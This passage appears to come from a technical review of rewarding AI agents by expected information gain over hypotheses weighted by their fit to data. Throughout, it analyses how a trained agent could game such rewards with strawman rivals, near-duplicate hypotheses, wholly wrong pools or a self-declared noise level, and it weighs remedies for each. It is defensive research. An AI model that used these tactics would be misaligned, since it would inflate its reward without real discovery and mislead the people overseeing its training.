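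The effect can appear without any gaming. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019) calls it model dilution. Every added model has some prior probability and some likelihood, so the best model's probability falls as the pool grows. Experimenters must either leave out models that might matter or accept too low a probability for the best one.

A cap on the size of the pool helps. Yuh and colleagues keep only a fixed number of equations, those with the highest marginal likelihoods. Murphy keeps up to 24 models in the chemistry experiments, and cuts this to six once the leading model has a weight above 0.9 and fits well. Neither system rewards the language model for its proposals, so neither encourages it to make many of them. If one did, 23 strawmen of the kind above could hold 19% of the weight in a pool of 24, enough for a yes/no test to earn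 0.70 bits.

A more direct remedy is a **prior budget**, a fixed share of the prior for all the rivals together. For example, the favourite could receive half the prior, and the rivals could divide the other half equally, however many there are. Each of the hundred strawmen then has a prior of 0.005. Each one's marginal likelihood is 0.01 times the favourite's, so the weights before normalising are 100 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.005 for the strawmen together and 0.5 for the favourite. The strawmen's joint weight after normalising is about 0.01, and the yes/no test that refutes them all earns at most 0.08 bits. Writing twice as many strawmen would halve the prior of each and leave their joint weight unchanged.

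The number of strawmen still matters slightly if one measurement can tell them all apart. Such a measurement can yield at most 0.15 bits with a hundred strawmen and 0.28 bits with a million. Rewarding the agent only for information about whether the favourite is true would remove this effect, but the agent would then get no reward for working out which of several serious rivals is right.

The budget should go to the hypothesis that fits best, not the one the agent names as its favourite. Otherwise the agent could name a strawman as its favourite and list the well-fitting law among the hundred rivals. The law would start with a prior of 0.005 and the named strawman with 0.5. After the data, the law and the named strawman would each have about a third of the weight, and the other 99 strawmen would share the rest. A measurement that separated all the hypotheses could then earn the agent 3.8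 bits.

When the budget is in the right place, adding strawmen to the pool reduces the agent's reward. Suppose the square and cube laws fit the existing data equally well. If they are the only hypotheses in the pool, they have equal weights, and a decisive test between them earns 1 bit. If the agent adds 99 strawmen, the cube law's share of the prior falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and the same test earns about 0.08 bits.

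Unfortunately, serious rivals dilute each other too. With twenty rivals that all fit as well as the favourite, the entropy is 4.4 bits with equal priors but only 3.2 bits under the budget. That is still far more than the 1 bit available with a single rival, so the agent has good reason to think of more than one.

### Near-duplicates

A flood of hypotheses can consist of near-copies of one idea. Suppose the data favour the square law over the cube law by 10 to 1, giving the cube law a weight of 0.09. An agent could list ten versions of the cube law, with exponents of 3.000, 3.001 and so on up to 3.009. If all the laws had equal priors, the ten versions would together hold half the weight, and the limit on the reward for a test against the square law would rise from 0.44 bits to 1 bit, although nothing about gravity has changed. The agent cannot earn anything by telling the copies apart, because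 they predict almost the same outcomes, but their weights still add up.

Murphy's agent removes exact duplicates but does not merge models that predict similar results. The same problem occurs in regression, where many models can differ only in which of several nearly identical variables they include. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes **dilution priors**, which divide a fixed amount of prior probability among the models in a redundant cluster. Under such a prior, the ten cube laws would share the prior probability of a single law, and their joint weight would return to 0.09.

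Someone then has to decide what counts as a cluster. One of the methods that *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) attributes to George uses the distances between pairs of models. For an agent's pool, a natural distance is the divergence between two hypotheses' predictions, averaged over the experiments the agent could run. Comparing predictions only on the existing data would merge hypotheses that a new experiment could separate.

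The choice of prior can matter more for a reward than for forecasting. The same review reports that Moser and Hofmarcher compared a uniform prior with two types of dilution prior. All three predicted about equally well but gave very different probabilities for which variables belonged in the model. A reward computed from such probabilities would therefore depend on which prior was used.

Stacking avoids the problem because a copy adds nothing to the blend of predictions, and *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes it as immune to duplicated models. But stacking weights are not the probabilities that the hypotheses are true, and they can reward an agent indefinitely for the same toss. Merging copies seems the better fix, but it would not by itself stop a flood of strawmen, because a hundred of them can each be wrong in a different way.

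### When every hypothesis in the pool is wrong

The weights are relative, so a strawman has a low weight only if the pool includes a hypothesis that fits the existing data better. An agent that writes the whole pool can leave that hypothesis out.

Suppose a coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and the pool contains only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time. Both fit the data terribly, and a fair coin would beat either by a factor of about 10²². But because they fit equally badly, each has a weight of 0.5, and the next toss earns 0.53 bits. A budget for rivals doesn't help here, because the pool has no good hypothesis to receive the other half of the prior.

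Ordinary data usually break such a tie. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens to model probabilities when the models are equally wrong. In their simplest case the coin is fair, and the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Because the coin is fair, the logarithm of the odds takes a random walk and tends to move further from zero as the tosses accumulate. After 1,000 tosses, a typical imbalance of 32 between heads and tails gives odds of about 400,000 to 1.

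With 1,000 tosses, only eleven of the 1,001 possible results, from 495 to 505 heads, leave both hypotheses with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. Yang and Zhu calculate that this happens in 27% of datasets of 1,000 tosses and in 0.9% of datasets of a million tosses. In the other datasets, one hypothesis has a probability above 0.99, and luck determines which one.

More data do help if one hypothesis is closer to the truth, but it can take a lot of data. When Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, the hypothesis of 0.6 became the worse of the two, yet it still received a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses. The rate of such errors stayed above 1% until there were more than 11,000 tosses.

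Yang and Zhu were mainly concerned with evolutionary trees, which biologists infer from DNA using simplified models of how sequences change. They simulated DNA from a known tree and analysed it with a model that wrongly assumed every site evolves at the same rate. With 10,000 sites, the analysis gave a wrong tree a probability above 0.99 in 16.6% of the datasets.

A pool of wrong hypotheses can make an agent's reward too high or too low. While the hypotheses fit the existing data equally well, the agent is rewarded for choosing between false answers. Once one fits clearly better, the reward nearly vanishes, although the agent has not found the right answer. Jones and Meng (2019) also warn in *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* that an experiment chosen to separate a set of models can be seriously sub-optimal if none of them is close to reality. Such designs tend to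 repeat a few conditions, which leaves little chance of noticing that all the models are wrong.

### Tests that every hypothesis can fail

The remedy is to test each hypothesis separately, as Buzzi-Ferraris and colleagues preferred. Olofsson and colleagues describe the test that Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed in 1983. If a model is correct and the measurement noise is known, its prediction errors should look like that noise. The test divides each error by the standard deviation of the noise, squares the results and adds them up. For a correct model, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with

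N · E − C

degrees of freedom, where N is the number of experiments, E is the number of quantities measured in each one and C is the number of fitted parameters. A sum far above this number means that the model misses by more than noise can explain.

Twenty force readings and one fitted constant leave 19 degrees of freedom, so a correct law would give a chi-squared sum above 30.1 only 5% of the time. A law whose typical miss is twice the noise would give a sum of about 80 and fail the test.

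We can identify the bad coins the same way. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time should give about 90 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of 3, so 50 heads is 13 standard deviations below what we'd expect. In Yang and Zhu's example, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is more than six standard deviations from what either hypothesis predicts.

With less data, however, a false hypothesis can both pass the test and get most of the weight. Suppose a fair coin gives 56 heads in 100 tosses. That result is 130 times as likely if the probability of heads is 0.6 as if it is 0.4, so the 0.6 hypothesis gets a weight of 0.992. It also passes the test, because it predicts 60 heads with a standard deviation of 4.9, and 56 is within one standard deviation of that. A fair coin gives a result at least this far from 50 heads, in either direction, in 27% of runs.

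The test also depends on who sets the noise level. An agent that could declare its instrument three times noisier than it is would divide every sum by nine, and most bad laws would pass.

Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, built a related check into CARTOGRAPH, a system that chooses experiments to distinguish the models in a fixed library. After each round it computes two numbers:

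- the residual ρ, which measures how far the best-fitting model misses the observations, relative to their size
- the gap in BIC between the best model and the runner-up

CARTOGRAPH identifies a model as correct only if ρ is small enough and the gap between the model and the runner-up is large enough. If ρ later rises above its threshold, the system withdraws the identification and flags the library as inadequate.

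Shah and Kartik tried this on simulated drug data, with a library of three models of how the body absorbs and clears a drug taken by mouth. In three simulations the true mechanism was missing from the library. Each time, CARTOGRAPH identified a wrong model in the first rounds, then withdrew the identification as more data came in. In a fourth simulation, the control, the true mechanism was a slightly altered version of one in the library, and CARTOGRAPH kept its identification. The final residuals were 0.26, 0.33 and 0.34 for the missing mechanisms and 0.13 for the control. With the residual threshold at 0.25, the system got all four right, but at 0.30 it would have accepted one wrong model, and at 0.35 all three.

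The best-fitting model's predicted uncertainty did not indicate a problem in any of these cases, because a wrong model can make predictions with very low uncertainty.

Shah and Kartik also audited published claims from A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory that synthesises inorganic materials. A-Lab had reported full or partial success for 40 target compounds. A later manual re-analysis confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. The audit's residual combined the misfit of the measured diffraction pattern, the share of the sample that was not the target compound, and the share of the largest other compound. This residual flagged all four inconclusive claims and passed 32 of the 36 confirmed ones.

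That is encouraging, but four cases are very few. Shah and Kartik set the threshold using confirmed successes from the same collection, and resampling those successes gave thresholds from 0.50 to 1.09, compared with the 0.78 they used. A simpler rule based only on the share of the target compound did equally well. The audit also tested finished claims about materials, not rewards for experiments, so it mainly supports the general idea that an absolute check can catch what a ranking misses.

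A reward could use such a check by staying at zero until at least one hypothesis in the pool passes. The agent with the two bad coins would then have to write a better hypothesis before it could earn anything. Murphy's agent uses a similar check without a reward, asking the language model for new models when its best one predicts too poorly. The check uses the median error, so one informative failure among many good predictions may not trigger the request.

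Another option is to add a broad hypothesis that the agent cannot remove. For coins, it could be that the bias is unknown, with a uniform prior. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, this hypothesis would beat each of the bad coins by about 2 × 10²¹ to 1, and the reward for telling the bad coins apart would disappear. Murphy's pool contains no such hypothesis. For scientific laws, the broad hypothesis might be a Gaussian process, a flexible model that can follow almost any smooth curve. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* uses one as a reference for weighting simpler models, and finds that these weights tend to favour a more diverse set of models than ordinary Bayesian probabilities do.

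### The cost of a well-supported favourite

The entropy bound applies equally to strawmen and serious challenges. If the existing data favour a hypothesis by 99 to 1 over everything else in the pool, no experiment that tests it can earn more than about 0.08 bits. An agent rewarded this way will turn to other questions.

If the weights are right, the agent should have little incentive to test a hypothesis with a weight of 0.99, because a decisive test would confirm it 99 times out of 100. But the weights may be overconfident, as in Yang and Zhu's examples, and then the agent has little incentive to test a hypothesis that ought to be challenged.

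Even correct weights don't reflect what is at stake. Murphy derives expected information gain as a special case of the **value of information**, the amount by which seeing a result first is expected to improve a decision. In this case, the decision is only how probable to say each model is. Suppose that acting on a false favourite would lose a million dollars, and that its rival has a weight of 0.01. A decisive test could then be worth up to $10,000, though its expected information gain is only 0.08 bits. Rewards based on stakes would keep important hypotheses under test, but an agent that could set the stakes would have a reason to write rival hypotheses that sound alarming.

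The agent can also earn something by measuring a hypothesis's parameters more precisely. Yuh and colleagues choose experiments by the information about the equation and its parameters together:

I(Y; M, Θ | D) = I(Y; M | D) + I(Y; Θ | M, D).

Here Θ stands for the parameters. The first term is the gain discussed so far. The second uses the weights to average the information about each equation's parameters. Under this score, a nearly certain law is still worth an experiment if its constants are uncertain.

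The entropy of the weights limits only the first term. Precisely measuring a poorly known constant might yield 10 bits, so a strawman with a weight of 0.01 could add 0.1 bits through its parameters alone. An agent could also inflate the second term by giving its favourite hypothesis a constant that nobody needs to know. The combined score seems suitable for choosing experiments, as Yuh and colleagues use it, but using it as a reward would lose much of the protection that the entropy limit provides.

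The quick approximation that Murphy's agent uses to rank experiments has no upper bound. It is the weighted variance of the models' predictions divided by the noise variance. If a rival with a weight of 0.01 differs from the favourite by 100 standard deviations of the noise, the score is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99, while the exact information gain is at most 0.08 bits.

### Paying for the forecast or for the result

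So far the agent's reward has been the expected gain, which depends only on the hypotheses and the choice of experiment. The reward could instead depend on what the experiment finds. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) writes the expected gain as the average of the log posterior minus the log prior. This suggests rewarding the agent for how much the result changes the weights, measured by the divergence of the new weights from the old.

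A decisive test between a favourite of weight 0.99 and a rival of weight 0.01 can produce two rewards. If the favourite wins, its weight rises to 1 and the agent's reward is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits. If the rival wins, its weight rises to 1 and the reward is log₂(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits. The rival should win one time in a hundred, so the average reward is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.08 bits, the same as the expected gain.

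The average realised reward differs from the expected reward if the rival's weight is wrong. At a weight of 0.01, testing a strawman that can never win earns the agent a realised reward of 0.0145 bits every time, less than a fifth of the expected 0.08 bits. If the rival really has a one-in-ten chance, the realised reward averages 0.68 bits. Realised rewards therefore encourage the agent to look for rivals whose fit to the existing data understates their chances. With equal weights, though, the agent still earns a full bit for refuting a strawman.

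Rewarding the agent for the drop in entropy is a worse choice. Jones and Meng explain that, for any concave measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, the average drop cannot be negative. A single result can still increase the uncertainty. Suppose a test is wrong one time in ten, and its result favours the rival with weight 0.01. The rival's weight rises to 0.083 and the entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.41 bits, so the agent loses 0.33 bits of reward for a surprising result. If the reward were the divergence of the new weights from the old, the agent would gain 0.15 bits.

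The main drawback of realised rewards is noise. In the decisive test, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.66 bits, eight times the mean. Estimating the mean to within 10% would take about 6,700 attempts, so the reward is a poor training signal. In Kriz and colleagues' Twenty Questions experiments, the model trained on the expected gain also did better than the one rewarded for the answer it actually received.

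Faulty equipment can also inflate the reward. If a loose cable produced a false upset in 2% of tests, and the hypotheses made no allowance for it, the agent would earn an extra 0.13 bits per test on average, which is more than the test would earn with working equipment. Repeating any surprising experiment before rewarding it would help if the fault did not recur. For training, it looks safer to reward each test by its expected value, perhaps with a smaller bonus for upsets that someone has confirmed.

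### Floors and tempering

Setting a minimum weight, or floor, for each rival could keep well-supported hypotheses worth testing. If no rival can fall below 0.05, a decisive test of the favourite can always earn 0.29 bits.

If each rival's weight has a floor, a test that refutes a strawman can also earn a reward, and ten strawmen at the floor would hold half the weight and earn up to 1 bit. A floor on the rivals' joint weight would stop added strawmen from raising the reward, but refuting a single absurd rival would still earn 0.29 bits. A floor is therefore safe only for rivals that have passed an absolute test of fit, and even those rivals should share one floor.

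**Tempering** raises each marginal likelihood to a power τ between 0 and 1 before computing the weights:

wᵢ ∝ p(mᵢ) · p(D | mᵢ)^τ.

At τ = 1 these are the ordinary weights, and at τ = 0 the data have no effect. With τ = 0.5, odds of 10,000 to 1 become 100 to 1. Sequential Monte Carlo also raises the likelihood to a power, but only as a step in the calculation, and the power always ends at 1.

Unlike a floor, tempering still separates bad rivals from hopeless ones. When the data put the odds against a rival at 3 to 1, tempering with τ = 0.5 raises its weight from 0.25 to 0.37. When the odds are 10¹² to 1, the weight rises only to one in a million, and refuting the rival earns about 0.00002 bits. The reward rises most for strawmen between these extremes. Refuting the coin that lands heads one time in ten would earn up to 0.07 bits after the ten tosses, about 60 times as much as without tempering.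 The joint weight of the hundred strawmen under the prior budget would rise from 0.01 to 0.09, and the yes/no test that refutes them all would earn up to 0.44 bits instead of 0.08.

Tempering is most justified when the data contain less information than they seem to. If an instrument records every reading ten times, treating the copies as independent raises every Bayes factor to the tenth power, and setting τ = 0.1 exactly reverses this. Real measurements are more often partly dependent, for example because they share a calibration error, and then the right power is harder to find.

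Tempering helps less when every hypothesis in the pool is wrong. With the coins of 0.4 and 0.6, a fixed τ of 0.1 shrinks each step of the random walk to a tenth of its size. The odds still drift towards one side, but they take 100 times as many tosses to become equally extreme. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted regression models that assumed constant noise to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the probability moved to worse and more complicated models. They propose a repair that also raises the likelihood to a power, but they set the power according to how well the models predict successive observations.

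When τ is used in a reward, the training designer should fix τ or the rule for learning it. An agent that could choose τ would set it to zero, and every strawman would be worth a full bit again.

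## What systems that use such weights have shown

In several systems built in 2026, a language model writes hypotheses, and the system weights them by their fit to existing data and uses the weights to choose the next experiment. The results show how well such weights pick out good hypotheses. They show less about strawmen, because the language model is not rewarded for the hypotheses it writes.

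### From logic to language models

The practice is older than language models. Adam, a robot that studied yeast, revised the probabilities of its hypotheses after its experiments. Its builders, including King, first described it in 2004. King contrasts Adam with its successor, Eve, which screened compounds for new drugs. Eve's design put more emphasis on searching chemical space efficiently than on testing rival explanations, and King traces today's self-driving laboratories back to it. A laboratory has little need to weight explanations if its only goal is to find the best compound.

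Language models made it practical to consider rival explanations again, because researchers no longer had to list them all in advance. In 2024, Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a system that chooses experiments by their information gain about rules that a language model proposes in ordinary language. In 2026, Prystawski and colleagues did something similar for psychology with auto-psych, whose hypotheses are models of human cognition. Information gain requires a probability for each hypothesis, so both systems need weights of some kind. In ModelSMC (Wahl and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes models and the system weights them by marginal likelihood, as Yuh and colleagues note, but it works on a fixed dataset and runs no experiments.

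Two systems from the second half of 2026 combine evidence weights with the choice of experiments, and both come with detailed tests.

### How the Model Discovery Agent works

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent works through a fixed budget of experiments as follows.

1. A language model reads a description of the problem and the first few observations, and writes candidate models. In some tasks the researcher also supplies a few standard ones.
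2. Numerical routines fit each model to all the data so far and compute its weight, using either BIC or sequential Monte Carlo.
3. The agent searches the possible experiments for the one on which the weighted models disagree most.
4. It runs that experiment, adds the result to the data and recomputes the weights.
5. If the best model still misses by too much, the language model proposes more candidates, usually after seeing how the current ones go wrong. The agent weights the newcomers on all the data and drops the models with the lowest weights.
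6. It returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The language model never sets a weight directly, but it does choose parameter bounds. Murphy warns that these bounds can inflate a model's score if the language model has already seen the data.

The disagreement in step 3 is the weighted variance introduced earlier. For a single measured quantity, it is

V(x) = Σₘ wₘ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))² / σ².

Here μₘ(x) is the average outcome that model m predicts for experiment x, μ̄(x) is the weighted average of those predictions, and σ² is the noise variance. Murphy starts from the expected information gain and treats the pool's combined prediction as a single Gaussian with the same variance, which turns the gain into ½ log₂(1 + V) bits. Murphy then drops the logarithm to get this formula.

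Suppose two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 predict 10 and 16, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The weighted average prediction is 11.8, V is 1.89, and the Gaussian formula gives 0.77 bits. That overstates the gain, because the real prediction has two peaks and is less uncertain than a Gaussian of the same width. If the noise is the same everywhere, dropping the logarithm changes the size of the score but not the Gaussian formula's ranking of experiments, since both formulas rise with V.

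Murphy prefers V to the exact gain because estimating the exact gain by simulation is slow and the results are noisy, which makes it hard to search thousands of possible experiments for the best one.

### Enzymes, glucose and neurons

Murphy's largest test uses ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The agent controls seven conditions (four concentrations, enzyme amount, temperature and acidity), measures the reaction rate, and tries to find the formula behind it. Nine of the reactions follow standard textbook laws, and the other 48 combine several mechanisms. The agent started with three observations, the nine textbook laws and up to 12 proposals from a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It then chose 22 experiments, weighting the candidate formulas by BIC.

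After all 25 observations, the agent's best formula predicted new conditions accurately enough to pass in 78.4% of runs. The main baseline, *LLM-AutoSciLab*, passed in 15.8% with the same language model. In the 115 of 171 runs where the baseline produced a usable formula at every stage, the agent's mean squared error was about 1/285 of the baseline's.

Murphy had to correct the baseline before making this comparison. When data were scarce, the baseline ranked some formulas by their error on the data used to fit them and others by their error on held-out data. Formulas with all seven variables then looked best, because they could nearly memorise ten observations. Ranking every formula on the same held-out data cut the baseline's error at that stage to about a ninth of its previous value.

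In the first of two further tests that help explain the agent's success, Murphy removed the language model and left only the nine textbook laws. After 15 observations, the pass rate was 33 percentage points lower overall and 40 points lower on the 48 combined mechanisms. Both versions passed every time on the nine textbook reactions. So BIC weights and 15 observations were enough when the pool contained the right law, and the language model helped mostly by adding laws that the pool lacked.

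The second test compared experiments chosen by disagreement with random ones on 12 of the reactions. After 15 observations, the error with chosen experiments was 31% of the error with random ones when BIC set the weights, and 13% when sequential Monte Carlo set them. The BIC version had a third of the error of the sequential Monte Carlo version. This is surprising because BIC is the cruder approximation, but the two versions also differed in their hypothesis priors and in how they handled parameters. Murphy cautions that better predictions do not necessarily mean better estimates of the evidence.

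One run shows that a high weight can be provisional. The true reaction combined three mechanisms. After six observations, none of the models fitted well enough, so the agent requested more data. After eight, one model held more than 0.9 of the weight and its typical error was at most 5%, so the agent cut the pool to six models. At 15 observations the fit was again inadequate, and the language model proposed a new law that ranked first and sharply reduced the error. If an agent had been rewarded for expected information gain in the meantime, the weight above 0.9 would have implied that there was little left to learn.

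The final law can also be wrong. In another reaction, the rate rose as a power of the substrate concentration without levelling off. After 15 observations, the agent settled on a law that does level off and failed the test, while *LLM-AutoSciLab*'s power law passed.

In GlucoseBench, Murphy's second test, the agent modeled 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. It started with two six-hour episodes of glucose and insulin readings per patient, then chose four more from a menu of meals and insulin doses. The agent predicted glucose better than two conventional statistical methods fitted to the same data, and better than a language model asked to predict the readings directly. It only tied with the statistical methods on insulin, which is easier to predict.

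This benchmark is a realistic case in which no hypothesis in the pool is true, because the simulator has 13 hidden quantities per patient and the agent's models can have at most six. Yet for one patient that Murphy examines, a single model held 99.81% of the weight after six episodes. The model was useful for prediction, but its weight was plainly not the probability that it was true. If all the remaining weight lay on one rival, the reward for an experiment that told the two apart could not have exceeded about 0.02 bits.

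NeuronBench, the third test, has six simulated neurons. In each experiment, the agent injects electrical pulses and receives 20 noisy voltage readings. The neurons themselves also behave randomly, because their ion channels open and close by chance. Murphy compared models that include this randomness with deterministic models, giving both the same candidate structures and the same ten experiments. The models with randomness predicted much better, whether the weights came from BIC or sequential Monte Carlo. In this test, including the randomness mattered more than the method of computing the evidence. On one neuron, the error was 0.38 for the models with randomness and sequential Monte Carlo, and 7.41 for the deterministic models with BIC.

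### Bayesian Model Discovery

Yuh and colleagues' system, Bayesian Model Discovery, follows nearly the same loop. It differs mainly in how it scores experiments and in what information it gives the language model.

The language model (Claude Opus 5.5) starts by writing 12 equations based on the first few observations. After each experiment it writes three more, and the system keeps the 12 with the highest marginal likelihoods. Every fifth round, the language model can also nominate up to two discarded equations to be tried again on the current data. This partly addresses the risk that pruning discards a law because of misleading early evidence.

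The system computes its combined score for the equation and its parameters from the full predictive distributions instead of Murphy's variance. In three of its four benchmarks, it hides the variable names and task description. The language model receives only numbers and ranges, so it cannot identify an enzyme reaction and reproduce the textbook formula.

The four benchmarks are ChemBench, NewtonBench, BoxingGym (mostly ecological and statistical processes) and ForceBench (forces that the agent must infer from moving bodies). Yuh and colleagues report that their system had the lowest final prediction error on all four, compared with direct prediction by a language model and several agents. The comparison is uneven in places. For example, only eight of *LLM-AutoSciLab*'s 15 BoxingGym runs produced results that could be included in the error curves.

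In one run, none of the equations in the first pool had the right form. After nine observations, the language model proposed an equation that did, an exponential approach to a limit, and it immediately ranked first. Another equation later ranked above it for a while, but the correct one stayed in the pool and eventually returned to first place. A reward that depended on the weights would have fluctuated with them.

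In an earlier set of runs, choosing experiments at random led to a higher final error than choosing them only for information about which equation was right. The error was about 1.5 times as high on ChemBench, 4 times on ForceBench and 5 times on BoxingGym. Also considering information about parameters reduced the error further on all three benchmarks. Each version of the system wrote its own starting pool, so some of the difference may come from luck in the proposals.

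Yuh and colleagues also varied the information given to the language model. The system normally shows it each equation's weight, its fitted parameters, and where its predictions don't match the data. Final errors on ChemBench and ForceBench were lowest with all this information and highest with none. The weights therefore help in proposing hypotheses as well as judging them, at least when the proposer is trying to find the right law.

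### Twelve equations and one true law

The most direct evidence about the weights comes from a separate study. Yuh and colleagues held the pool and the data fixed to test whether choosing by marginal likelihood works better than letting the language model choose.

For each of 217 runs, the researchers collected 20 observations under randomly chosen conditions. They showed the first ten to Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote 11 equations, and then added the true equation, making 12. The language model saw all 20 observations and chose an equation. Separately, the researchers used sequential Monte Carlo to compute the marginal likelihood of every equation on the same 20 observations, and selected the equation with the highest value.

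To compare prediction errors fairly, the researchers fitted the parameters of both choices in the same way. The errors in the table are relative to the language model's errors when it predicted the outcomes directly, without an equation.

| Benchmark | Runs | True law chosen by language model | True law chosen by evidence | Error with language model's choice | Error with evidence's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
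| ChemBench | 90 | 98.9% | 96.7% | 0.351 | 0.349 |
| BoxingGym | 27 | 18.5% | 63.0% | 1.388 | 0.667 |
| ForceBench | 30 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.174 | 0.036 |
| NewtonBench | 70 | 90.0% | 78.6% | 0.219 | 0.247 |
| Overall | 217 | 79.3% | 84.8% | 0.369 | 0.214 |

Overall, choosing by evidence raised correct identification from 79.3% of runs to 84.8% (from 172 runs to 184) and cut the relative error from 0.369 to 0.214. The number of correct runs rose by 12 on BoxingGym and ten on ForceBench, but fell by eight on NewtonBench and two on ChemBench.

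The overall rate also depends on the mix of runs. ChemBench supplies 90 of the 217 runs, and the language model was nearly perfect there, leaving almost no room for improvement. If each benchmark counted equally, identification would rise from 64% to 80%. The overall error already counts the benchmarks equally, which is one reason it improves more.

The drop on NewtonBench is a reason not to treat the marginal likelihood as a neutral way to compare hypotheses. Two explanations seem plausible. The study gave every equation the same hypothesis prior, whereas the language model could favour a formula that looked like a physical law. The parameter priors may also have matched the constants in these laws poorly, which would lower the marginal likelihood of the true equation even if it fitted well. A description-length prior might help with the first problem, but the second would require better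 parameter priors.

Even so, the result is encouraging for the defence against strawmen. The 11 alternatives were serious attempts to explain half of the same data, so they were probably much harder to tell apart from the true law than a rival in which force grows a thousandfold. With only 20 observations, evidence still ranked the true law first in more than four fifths of the runs.

But inserting the true law removes the hardest part of discovery. The study therefore cannot show whether the language model would have written the right equation, or how the weights behave when no one has written it. The study also did not involve choosing experiments, since the 20 conditions were random.

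It also scored only the top-ranked equation. A reward depends on the size of every weight, and those sizes can be wrong even if the right equation usually comes first. Suppose there were a single rival, and the true law came first with a weight of 0.6 in one run and 0.999 in another. Both runs would count as correct identifications, but the expected reward for a further experiment could be up to 0.97 bits in the first and only 0.011 in the second. Testing the weights as a basis for reward would require checking whether hypotheses with a weight of 0.9 are true about 90% of the time.

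### Choosing experiments by disagreement alone

*LLM-AutoSciLab* describes a system that does not use evidence weights. After each experiment, the system refits its hypotheses and measures their errors. It also refits them to resampled versions of the data and lowers its confidence in any hypothesis whose form or predictions change a lot. Once confidence is high, it stops looking for experiments that separate the hypotheses and starts refining the leading one.

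The filter uses existing data, so it could remove an obvious strawman, but it doesn't penalize hypotheses gradually as their fit gets worse. When a system chooses experiments by disagreement alone, a hypothesis that barely passes the filter can influence the choice as much as one that fits far better. If such a system rewarded disagreement, an agent would do best to write extreme rivals that fit just well enough to pass.

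The approach worked well for choosing experiments in the system's own tests, which used the small language model GPT-4o-mini. The system recovered the correct form of the law in 67.6% of NewtonBench tasks, compared with 24.5% for the best baseline. On gene network tasks, it recovered the whole network 31.1% of the time, compared with 6.7%. Performance fell substantially on all the benchmarks when the researchers stopped using the hypotheses to choose experiments.

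The results on enzyme reactions were closer. *LLM-AutoSciLab* scored 35.1%, and Bayesian experimental design over a set of candidate models scored 31.6%. The Bayesian method did better on the easy reactions, with 77.8% against 55.6%, but found none of the hard ones, where *LLM-AutoSciLab* found 42.9%. This is probably because the Bayesian method's candidates covered the standard laws and few others. Weighting cannot make up for a hypothesis missing from the set, as Murphy also found after removing the language model.

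In Yuh and colleagues' tests, by contrast, *LLM-AutoSciLab* never recovered the exact form of a NewtonBench law. It often chose a broader formula that included the true law as a special case. The two sets of results are hard to compare, because Yuh and colleagues hid the variable names, added noise, used fewer tasks and applied their own test of equivalence.

The large gap between the weighted systems and *LLM-AutoSciLab* does not measure the value of the weights, because the systems also differ in how they fit formulas, how many hypotheses they keep and, in Murphy's tests, whether they start with the textbook laws. A cleaner test would run one system twice from the same proposals, once with evidence weights in the disagreement measure and once with equal weights. Yuh and colleagues' fixed-pool test comes close, but it tests the choice of a law rather than the choice of an experiment.

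### Training on expected information gain

All these systems use an experiment's score only to choose what to do next. In the Twenty Questions experiments described earlier, Kriz and colleagues instead used expected information gain to train a model. The 200 animals in their fixed pool start each game with equal weights, and the training program updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each answer.

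If the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is "yes", which has a probability of 0.98 for a dog and 0.02 for a trout, the trout's weight falls to about a fiftieth of the dog's. A later question that separates only those two then earns very little reward. Because an animal has no unknown parameters, this is the same as weighting by the marginal likelihood of the existing data. The reward therefore already weights hypotheses by their fit to the data, but the trained model cannot change the pool of hypotheses.

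The model improved on the topics it was trained on, and also on plants, celebrities and countries, which had not appeared in training. It learned to reason before asking each question, and a version trained to ask questions directly did not improve as reliably on new topics. Kriz and colleagues then trained a separate model on guessing games about diseases and tested it on simulated medical consultations. Its questions led to the correct diagnosis in 94.7% of dermatology cases, up from 90.5%, and in 90.2% of cases from other specialties, up from 84.8%. These gains are only four and five extra cases, so they could be partly luck.

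In these comparisons, ASIG, a training method by Hartmann and colleagues (2026), comes closest to using rival hypotheses that the model wrote itself. As Kriz and colleagues describe it, the language model generates the candidate answers, discards those that conflict with the answers received so far, and supplies the probabilities used to compute the reward. Discarding candidates is a crude form of weighting by fit to the data, since it gives every inconsistent candidate a weight of zero and keeps the rest.

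In Kriz and colleagues' tests, ASIG on its own did not improve on the untrained model. It did much better when the model reasoned before each question, but trailed the model trained with a fixed pool on three of the four categories and roughly matched it on the fourth, celebrities. Kriz and colleagues attribute the difference to a more reliable training signal from the external pool and probabilities, which is a reason to distrust self-written pools even when nobody is exploiting them.

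The ASIG comparison doesn't show whether training leads the model to write strawman candidates. ASIG rewards the question, but the same model also writes the candidates. The comparison measured success at the game and information gained, and changes in these measures might not show whether the candidates had become weaker. The consistency filter also couldn't exclude strawmen at the start of a game, when there are no answers for them to contradict.

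The evidence for data-fit weights therefore comes from proposers that have no incentive to game the reward. Yuh and colleagues instruct the language model to propose the equation it judges most likely to have generated the observations. Murphy's agent likewise seeks models that explain what the current ones miss. If the proposer were earning the reward, the entropy bound would still limit how much it could gain by refuting a badly fitting rival. But training on the reward would also give it an incentive to look for rivals that the data cannot yet rule out, and none of these experiments measures how often it would find them.

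## When there are few observations

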